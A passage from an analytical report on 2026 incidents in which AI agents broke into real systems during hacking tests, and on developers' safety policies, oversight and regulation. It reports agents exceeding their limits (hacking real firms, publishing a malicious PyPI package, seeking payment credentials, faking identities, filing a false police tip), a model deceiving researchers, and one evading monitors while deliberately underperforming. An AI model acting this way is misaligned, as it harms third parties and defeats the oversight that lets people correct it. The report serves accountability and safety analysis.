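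Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week began after all three missed warnings and ended before OpenAI noticed the attack, so the investigators could examine how the agents behaved but not how well OpenAI had supervised them. The public has only OpenAI's account of the 27 June decision. Redwood Research adds that the investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and that checking its claims was not part of their task.

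OpenAI could also redact the investigators' text. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued against calling the work independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. That seems too strong, since the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but the narrow scope is a weakness. METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review such investigations, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

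### Four break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and a week later published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth case in August and published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in September.

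In every case, Claude had to break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had mistakenly left a connection open.

| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort the task | Unauthorised access |
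| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program on PyPI, the main public source of Python software | 15 systems installed it, and Claude entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | Unauthorised access |

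Opus 4.7's mistake is the most relevant to office work. It recognised that the company was real, but took the matching name as a sign that it was part of the exercise, and hardly questioned this. An agent choosing between two suppliers with nearly identical names could make the same mistake. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran parts of the task with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clear information about permissions seems to help.

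Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. To buy a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, then found a free email provider that didn't require a phone number. Its program stayed online for about an hour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Throughout, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic reran the task with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

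Nobody caught the break-ins as they happened. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three companies in the July disclosure hadn't noticed them. The oldest of those three cases dated from April, about three months before the search that found them. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 records, missed it, and staff found it only while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

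In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. But by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Early accounts of an incident, including the developer's own, therefore deserve some caution.

Later checks showed that the hacking filters that protect Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three July cases, and auto mode would have blocked two. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from its automatic reviewer.

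Anthropic has added tests for this behaviour and set stricter requirements for testing partners. It has also introduced a live monitor, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. Newer models have improved but still perform poorly. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. METR is due to investigate all four incidents on much better terms than the investigators had at OpenAI, with at least eight weeks and access to records from outside the period in which the incidents happened.

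### Similar cases at Meta, Google and OpenAI

Other developers have had similar accidents. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models hacked a real website after an outside laboratory mistakenly gave the model internet access (Digital Trends, *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*).

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). The problem therefore extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, but these cases do not show whether Meta or Google noticed any sooner than those two companies did.

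### The British institute's tests

The UK's AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had also asked agents to retrieve hidden text from a simulated network, but this time it had given them internet access deliberately. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and hadn't told the agents what they must not do online.

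Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute attributed 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, in a breakdown quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%.

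In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to try to get malicious code into a real software project. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) also reported the fake identities. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the behaviour was more severe than the institute had expected.

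AISI responded faster than the companies had. It quickly declared an incident and ended the tests after detecting the activity. It published its findings on 4 August, a week after the last unauthorised action. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its hacking tests.

The missing rules probably contributed. In AISI's later simulations, GPT-6 Astra rarely attacked outside targets once it had an explicit limit. Still, few human testers would assume they could deceive strangers because no rule mentioned the internet. This case is also more relevant to computer use than the other break-ins, because opening accounts and writing to people are ordinary screen tasks that a persistent agent with its own email address could do without any hacking skill.

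### Forms on real websites

The cases closest to everyday computer use are the mildest. In October, Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

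The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site's records marked the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police.

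The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the 7 October date. The website's spam handling, rather than any Anthropic safeguard, kept the harm small. A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or raised a family's hopes.

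The design of the task seems at least as much to blame as the model. Anthropic had told an agent to do things on random live websites, and filling in a form is an obvious thing to do there. In another case, Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. That should worry customers more, because an agent could make the same mistake when a bookkeeper asks it to prepare a payment but leave a person to send it. Fortune doesn't specify whether Claude clicked through these forms or sent them by code, but the recipient gets the same form either way.

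Anthropic notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects third parties from Anthropic's tests but makes the tests less realistic. Customers' agents will still use live websites, so some failures may now appear there first.

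### Harm to customers

None of these cases involved a customer's agent going wrong in ordinary use. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler made the same point about the summer's disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. It warned that treating them as one problem would lead to the wrong remedies, because different controls had failed in each case.

Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, which repeats a report in the Guardian, describes a study that documented nearly 700 real-world cases of agents acting against their users' direct orders. The cases involved models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and X. Reported misbehaviour rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. Some of those users may well have lost files or money, but the total doesn't show how many cases were that serious and how many were as minor as an ignored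 formatting request. The increase is also hard to interpret, because greater use of agents could have produced it even if the agents behaved no worse.

The table separates harm that a developer or victim has confirmed from failures that researchers have produced in controlled tests.

| Kind of harm | Confirmed in these disclosures | Produced in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or deleted data | Hugging Face's code and the records of the company that Opus 4.7 attacked | Claude Sonnet 4.5, in OSGuard |
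| False information sent to others | The police tip | GPT-6 Astra, in Apollo Research's test |
| Unauthorised payments | None | GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's office test |
| Prompt injection against a customer | None | OpenAI's browser agent, in the resignation email test |

The two entries of "none" don't mean that customers are safe. OpenAI trains its models on attacks found in real use, so attackers are evidently trying. A successful prompt injection may also never reach the public record. If instructions in a PDF make an agent pay the wrong account and delete the email, the bookkeeper sees only a payment from a properly logged-in session. The firm would probably complain to its bank, which might record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud. Attackers have strong reasons to keep working methods secret and researchers have strong reasons to publish them, so public evidence will contain many more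 demonstrations than reports of real attacks, whatever the true numbers are.

Among the confirmed cases, the message board most closely resembles a prompt injection. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the Hugging Face attack because they drew other agents away from their assigned work. No attacker had written the messages, but the agents acted on text from a source with no authority over them. Firms that let several agents share a folder or an inbox may face a similar risk.

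### What the disclosures show about oversight

Anthropic's disclosures are good evidence that it can investigate itself. It found break-ins that two of the victims had missed, searched hundreds of millions of records for more, withdrew its milder explanation and published the full record of the worst case. OpenAI disclosed the decision of 27 June, which it could have left out, and in September published six further reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Both companies needed some oversight to have this much to disclose.

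The detection times point the other way.

| Case | Who noticed first | Time from the action to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days before OpenAI made the connection |
| Claude, three July cases | Anthropic, in old records | About 3 months for the oldest |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, in old records | About 7 months |
| False police tip | Anthropic | 81 days before the police knew |
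| AISI's tests | AISI | 10 days at most |

Even these times may have been partly due to luck. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its incident, and OpenAI identified its agents' role partly because Hugging Face had already detected the break-in and could match the stolen credentials. If Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in, as two of Claude's victims did not notice theirs, several of these incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

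The evidence suggests that by July both companies could reconstruct what their agents had done but could not reliably stop them in time. Reconstruction helps improve training and tests. It does little for a bookkeeper whose payment clears the same day, because every delay in the table is too long to recover the money.

The companies may do better in their products than these times suggest. OpenAI's real-time monitoring covers all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in released products, while coverage of its research systems was patchier. Both companies have also improved their research monitoring since the summer. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents, though it already knew what to look for. Detection also doesn't guarantee containment. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that laboratories could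 no longer guarantee agents would stay inside their test environments.

### Why incident counts cannot rank developers

It is tempting to count the incidents and conclude that Anthropic's agents are the most dangerous. But the number of incidents a developer reports depends on four things:

- reported incidents = *N* × *r* × *d* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of tasks the developer's agents perform, *r* is the share of tasks that go wrong, *d* is the share of those failures that someone notices, and *p* is the share of noticed failures that the developer publishes. Only *r* describes how safe the agents are.

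The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how many failures it notices and publishes, as well as on how often its agents fail. Suppose two developers each run a million tasks. At the first, 0.01% of tasks go wrong, staff notice 80% of the failures, and the company publishes all the failures they notice, which makes 80 reports. At the second, 0.05% go wrong, staff notice 10% of the failures, and the company publishes half of those, which makes 25. The second developer's agents fail five times as often, yet it reports fewer than a third as many incidents. Anthropic's count rose from three to four because the company looked harder, not because Claude got worse in August.

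The number of incidents also depends on the unit of counting. The Hugging Face attack counts as one incident, although about 1,200 agents used the message board that week. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven agents, each working alone. AISI's case could count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. A simple total gives the false police tip the same weight as the theft of a company's private code.

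Incident rates would be better than totals, but they depend heavily on the conditions of the runs. Anthropic's three July cases came from six runs among roughly 141,000, or about 0.004%. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs at AISI, about 5,000 times as often. The difference between the models can't explain most of that gap. AISI gave its agents internet access and no rules about using it, while most of Anthropic's runs probably never got online.

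Developers that report nothing are the hardest to judge. None of the test incidents described here involved xAI, which could mean that its agents stayed within their limits or that nobody checked. Grok 4.7 cheated at a high rate in Gray Swan's tests, so it is difficult to assume that xAI's agents behaved well.

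## Safety policies, release decisions and outside assessments

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all have one, and none of these policies makes computer use a trigger in itself. A model that can sign in to a firm's bank account therefore gets extra safeguards only if it also crosses another threshold, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon.

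### What triggers a safeguard

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve policies and found that most address the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The table gives newer versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies and adds OpenAI's second framework. The other five rows come from METR's comparison and the Frontier Model Forum's list of hacking thresholds. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

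| Policy | Dangers covered | Closest match to everyday harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Sabotage by AI with access to "sensitive assets" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | CBRN, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Theft by a model |
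| Google, April 2026 | CBRN, hacking, manipulation, AI research, stealth | "Tool use", when assessing the other dangers |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking | Widespread losses from fraud and scams |
| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | CBRN, hacking, advanced autonomy | Help with phishing |
| Amazon, as of December 2025 | CBRN, hacking, automated AI research | Hacking |
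| xAI, as of December 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Loss of control |

The thresholds in developers' safety policies are high. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers sabotage if it could lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Google's hacking threshold requires "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's first hacking threshold applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

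Anthropic's July policy has no threshold for hacking, although METR's comparison lists one from an earlier version. The main policy therefore doesn't specify what level of hacking ability would delay a Claude model. Anthropic's products do filter dangerous hacking requests, and the company handles California's legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats tool use as one of several general abilities to consider when assessing other dangers. If a model reaches none of the listed levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for release under the framework. The framework would therefore not stop Google from releasing an agent that often emailed the wrong client, though Google's other safety practices would still apply.

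Meta's policy comes closest to covering ordinary crime. One of the three hacking outcomes it lists is widespread economic damage from "scaled long form fraud and scams", which could include the dishonest bookkeeper's fake invoices if enough people did the same. However, Meta sets its thresholds by whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Criminals already send fake invoices without AI, so Meta could reasonably conclude that an agent that only made them cheaper to produce hadn't met the threshold.

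OpenAI (2026) published its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework's definition of loss of control includes a model acting by itself in a way that would be theft if a person did it. However, the framework is about severe harm, and OpenAI's benchmark for that is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

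Agents would have to misdirect 400,000 payments of $2,500 each to reach the $1 billion threshold, which is now conceivable with persistent agents. A single email that cost a million users $1,000 each would also reach it, if regulators counted the losses as one incident. The bookkeeper's firm could lose a month's takings and still be far below the threshold.

### The gap for everyday harm

Developers have a reasonable case for leaving small harms out of their safety policies. Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. A policy that tried to cover small harms such as misdirected payments as well as pandemics would probably address both badly. OpenAI and Anthropic also test for many everyday failures and publish the results in system cards.

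The system cards attach no consequence to their results. A capability threshold concerns the most a model can do, but the bookkeeper needs to know how often the agent gets an ordinary job wrong. Capability can rise while the error rate falls. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the higher of the company's two hacking thresholds, yet it makes fewer unauthorised transactions than its predecessor. A weaker model could stay below every threshold and still be much worse at paying invoices.

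Some harms are serious for the victim but too small for any of these policies to cover. For example, TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) mentions an incident in which Meta's Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger there.

Customers sometimes benefit from safeguards meant for larger dangers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the Critical rating requires stronger protections. After OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might reach that level, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools internally, and later extended similar monitoring to released products. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring in the company's research systems adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The bookkeeper's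 agent therefore has a monitor partly because the same model is good at hacking. A future agent that is poor at hacking but has a bad record on payments might not be monitored.

OpenAI's thresholds for loss of control are the most relevant to agents that overreach, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. The second of three tiers describes a model that works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model escaped detection while deliberately underperforming in tests, and sometimes while carrying out sabotage tasks. Evading detection only sometimes during sabotage may not count as doing so reliably, and OpenAI had told the model to try, so careful readers could disagree about whether Astra belongs in the second tier. This ambiguity makes it hard to hold OpenAI to the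 threshold.

OpenAI seems to accept that its written rules have fallen behind. It said in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the three categories in the table. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

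METR's comparison also shows that, as of December 2025, the policies of all seven companies in the table set conditions for halting a release, but Amazon's and xAI's set none for halting development. xAI's policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so it barely commits the company to using them.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's account of the tests, in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and attempted things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had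 expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

Less than a day later, OpenAI launched Dots, which work around the clock without human help. TechSpot said it might not be an ideal time to release a product with so much potential control. But Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, not the model OpenAI had just rejected.

It also restricted what dots can do on their own initiative. When a dot does background research that nobody asked for, it has read-only tools and can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser. Any follow-up action goes through separate checks, and users have to change passwords themselves. For the bookkeeper, a dot could find an unpaid invoice unprompted but would have to pass those checks before acting on it.

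OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release there, even at a commercial cost and with a rival product already on sale. It is also the clearest case of a developer stopping a release over behaviour that matters for office work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions. An agent that raises a spending limit to finish a payment presents the same problem.

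It is much less clear where the bar is. None of the three categories in the *Preparedness Framework* covers deceiving researchers or going beyond an assigned task, so OpenAI apparently relied on judgement or internal standards. GPT-6 Astra met the bar even though it tried to get past barriers in about a fifth of OpenAI's test runs. GPT-6.2 Astra also met it in November, with alignment results about as good as GPT-6 Astra's. These decisions fit a rule that a new model mustn't be noticeably worse than the last one. Such a rule would stop OpenAI's agents from getting worse, but it wouldn't establish that they were safe enough to begin with.

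Who applies the standards is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came two months after the reported disbanding, so someone at the company evidently still had the authority to stop a launch.

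OpenAI has slowed training as well. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment test before its own staff can use them. This requirement is closer to a fixed rule than the September decision was, though OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark for the test.

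### Anthropic's delays

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its models' risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to doing the latter on its own.

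Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in the policy's change log that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

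In October, Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet after Claude had submitted forms on real websites. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer list of measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company won't release new frontier models for general use until its misuse filters are better. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

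The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. This is a good reason to doubt that the delay will slow AI progress much, but the estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic might fix during those weeks. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the next model arrives almost on schedule.

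Neither measure changes much for people who already use Claude to operate a computer. Claude Fable 5.2 remains on sale, and better misuse filters won't prevent mistakes such as misreading an account number.

### Grades and reviews from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades whole companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts assessed eight developers in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The grades are a useful summary of how seriously each company takes safety in general. But they predate Muse and Dots, and they combine a company's plans for superintelligence with its record on present-day harm, so a bookkeeper can learn very little from them about the risk of letting an agent make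 payments.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at products instead, collecting public information on 30 agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and asking the developers to comment. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. OpenAI has since published tests of Dots as a product, so disclosure has improved for at least one major agent. The index measures openness, so a developer that tests thoroughly in private could still do badly on it.

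METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

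That criticism is notable because Anthropic's policy relies on risk reports to explain why its models are safe enough to release. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected of future models. Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic must get an external review of any risk report whose public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

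Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the public has to take METR's word for the central finding. The reviews concern the pace of AI research, so they are evidence about how candid Anthropic's reports are, not about whether Claude can safely use a bank's website. Nobody has published a similarly detailed review of the safeguards around Cowork, Dots or Muse.

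The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the April update an improvement overall but called its new governance section thin. It also noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Under the governance section, release depends on approval by "the appropriate governance function", but Google doesn't name the people or committee responsible.

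On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

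The statement has no scoring method and doesn't compare Anthropic with other developers, so it can't support the conclusion that Claude is riskier than its rivals. Its criticism of the text of the February change is fair, because the old policy bound Anthropic in situations where the new one leaves it a choice. But the change in text doesn't establish whether Anthropic's agents have become less safe, and the company's attack success rates fell steeply after February.

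### Duties to publish and duties to be safe

American state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to write down what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

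California's SB 53 has more force than a rule that only requires publication, because it legally requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. But developers choose most of the contents, so a framework may have no limit on unauthorised payments for an agent to breach. The law also defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is where OpenAI's figures come from. Its definition of reportable incidents is similarly narrow, so a developer that discovered a thousand misdirected payments would probably have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone. Customers would have to rely on their contracts and on general laws about negligence, payments and data protection.

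Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could catch a company that ignores its own rules, but it is less clear that an audit would help with activities the rules don't cover, such as everyday computer use.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks as well as document them. The accompanying code of practice, which METR quotes, calls for companies that sign it to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Act's definition of systemic risk depends partly on a model's reach, so a fault that affected very many customers might qualify even if the losses were well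 below $1 billion, but a single wrong transfer would not.

The European Commission also has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of these jurisdictions, only the EU has a law written for frontier AI that a regulator could plausibly use to take an unsafe model off the market.

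| Law | Duty to publish or report | Duty to reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, critical incidents within 15 days | Follow the company's own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework, critical incidents within 72 hours | Not established |
| EU AI Act | Documentation and serious incidents | Assess and reduce systemic risks |

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, according to Reuters. These would be the first big test of the European powers. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents, and by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

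*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't apply because it exempts research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and several of the models involved were unreleased at the time. But it excludes "testing in real world conditions". The companies can argue that their agents ended up in the real world by accident, and the Commission can reply that an exemption for laboratory work makes little sense once the work has left the laboratory, even by accident. The exemption seems harder to claim for Claude Opus 4.7 if it was already on sale when it attacked a real business.

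The outcome will mainly affect how developers test models before release. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it wouldn't protect the provider of an agent that people already use.
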